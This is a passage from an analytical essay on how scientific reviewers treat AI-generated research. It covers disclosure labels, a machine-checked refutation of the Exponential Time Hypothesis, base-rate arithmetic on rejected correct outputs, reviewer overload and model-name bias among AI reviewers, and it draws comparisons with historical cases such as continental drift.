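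The label may also affect reviewers' scores less as AI use becomes normal, because reviewers cannot mark down every paper relative to the others. Of 160 ICLR 2027 papers that Leysen and colleagues read, none reported using no AI, and 24 reported that AI had done research work largely on its own.

### A proof that nobody had to take on trust

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values can satisfy a long list of short logical conditions. Many other results in computer science depended on the hypothesis, so a claim that it was false would have upset a great deal of accepted work, much as Wegener's theory did.

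In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a proof that the program Lean had checked. Anthropic also published a refutation by one of its own models. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release. This response was much faster than that of geologists to the idea that continents move, which they took about 50 years to accept.

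This fits the prediction that machine-checked proofs meet little resistance, but it is a single, favourable case. The work came from a famous company and answered a question that specialists already considered important. A correct proof of an obscure theorem, submitted by an unknown person using an AI system, might still be rejected as uninteresting. Checking the proof in Lean would not address that objection. Two journals called Akerlof's paper trivial even though it was sound.

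Experts could check the result in this case without changing their opinion of AI, and the simpler proofs gave them reasons a person could follow. The case therefore doesn't show that they have stopped being wary of AI.

### How many rejected outputs are correct

Lists of vindicated ideas are a poor reference class, or set of past cases used to predict a new one, because they leave out the rejected ideas that were wrong. This weakens the argument people sometimes make that experts are probably wrong to dismiss AI work because they were wrong about continental drift, ulcers and quasicrystals.

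Suppose that reviewers reject 40% of correct AI outputs and 95% of wrong ones. If p is the share of all outputs that are correct, then

share of rejected outputs that are correct = 0.40p / (0.40p + 0.95(1 − p))

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs.

| Outputs that are correct | Correct but rejected | Wrong and rejected | Share of rejected outputs that are correct | Share of accepted outputs that are correct |
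|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 902.5 | 2% | 39% |
| 50% | 200 | 475 | 30% | 92% |

The reviewers are equally good in both rows. In the first, about one in 46 rejected outputs would be correct, so ignoring them might be reasonable. In the second, about one in three or four would be correct, and ignoring them would waste a lot of good work. Neither the reviewers' confidence nor the tone of their reports would show which row applied.

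Reviewers could reject many correct AI outputs even if only a small share of their rejections were mistaken. If AI systems produced 100,000 outputs, 5% were correct, and reviewers rejected 40% of the correct ones, they would reject 2,000 correct outputs. It would then be worth running automatic checks that need little compute on every output, even though any single rejected output would almost certainly be wrong.

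The best reference class for an AI result would be earlier outputs from the same system on the same kind of problem, checked by someone who did not select them for their success. Even that record goes out of date quickly, because a new version of the system can change the share of correct results within months. Reviewers who learned to distrust AI work when 5% of it was correct may keep the habit after the share has risen to half. Famous successes are no better as a guide, because a result such as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows what an AI system can do, but not how many of its other attempts failed.

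### Where the analogy fails

Wegener had one theory to defend, but a language model can generate thousands of ideas for experts to review. For their 2024 study, Si and colleagues had a model generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were not near-duplicates. Their reviewers took about 32 minutes per idea. At that rate, one reviewer would need over 2,100 hours, about a year of full-time work, to review all the ideas on a single topic, and more than 100 hours if a program removed the duplicates first.

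Conferences were already under strain. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, report that submissions to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 15,671 in 2024 to 21,575 in 2025. They also estimate that human reviews caught only about 31% of the critical flaws in a sample of papers, though an AI system helped decide what counted as a flaw. Reviewers under this pressure may reject good AI work because they don't have time to read it properly, which would raise false negatives even if reviewers had no dislike of novelty.

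An AI system also has no personal reputation to protect. A scientist who makes careless claims may lose colleagues' trust for years, which is part of why a good record is informative. The name of a model or company can partly replace a personal record, and it could be more informative, because anyone with access can test the same version on hundreds of problems with known answers. But reviewers may react to the name without testing the model. One of the AI reviewers in the labelling experiment lowered its average rating of identical papers by 0.73 points when the statement named ChatGPT as the agent and by 0.32 when it named Claude.

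Among the scientists in the famous cases, Marshall kept going through years of trials, while Morley gave up and lost much of the credit. An AI idea has no advocate like Marshall unless a person adopts it, and the preferences that Bao and colleagues found suggest that few people will adopt the strangest ideas. Many correct ideas could disappear after one rejection, with nobody to report what happened. However, AI systems often produce the same idea repeatedly, and two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A good idea that one reviewer rejects may therefore soon turn up again elsewhere.

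Quicker testing is the difference most likely to shorten disputes. Lean can check a proof without an expert's help, and many ideas in computing can be tested with some code and a few weeks of work. In other fields, the experiments themselves take time. An AI system can design a trial of an ulcer treatment in minutes, but doctors still have to wait a year to see whether the ulcers return. The old cases are therefore a poor guide to disputes about AI mathematics, but a much better one to disputes about AI medicine.
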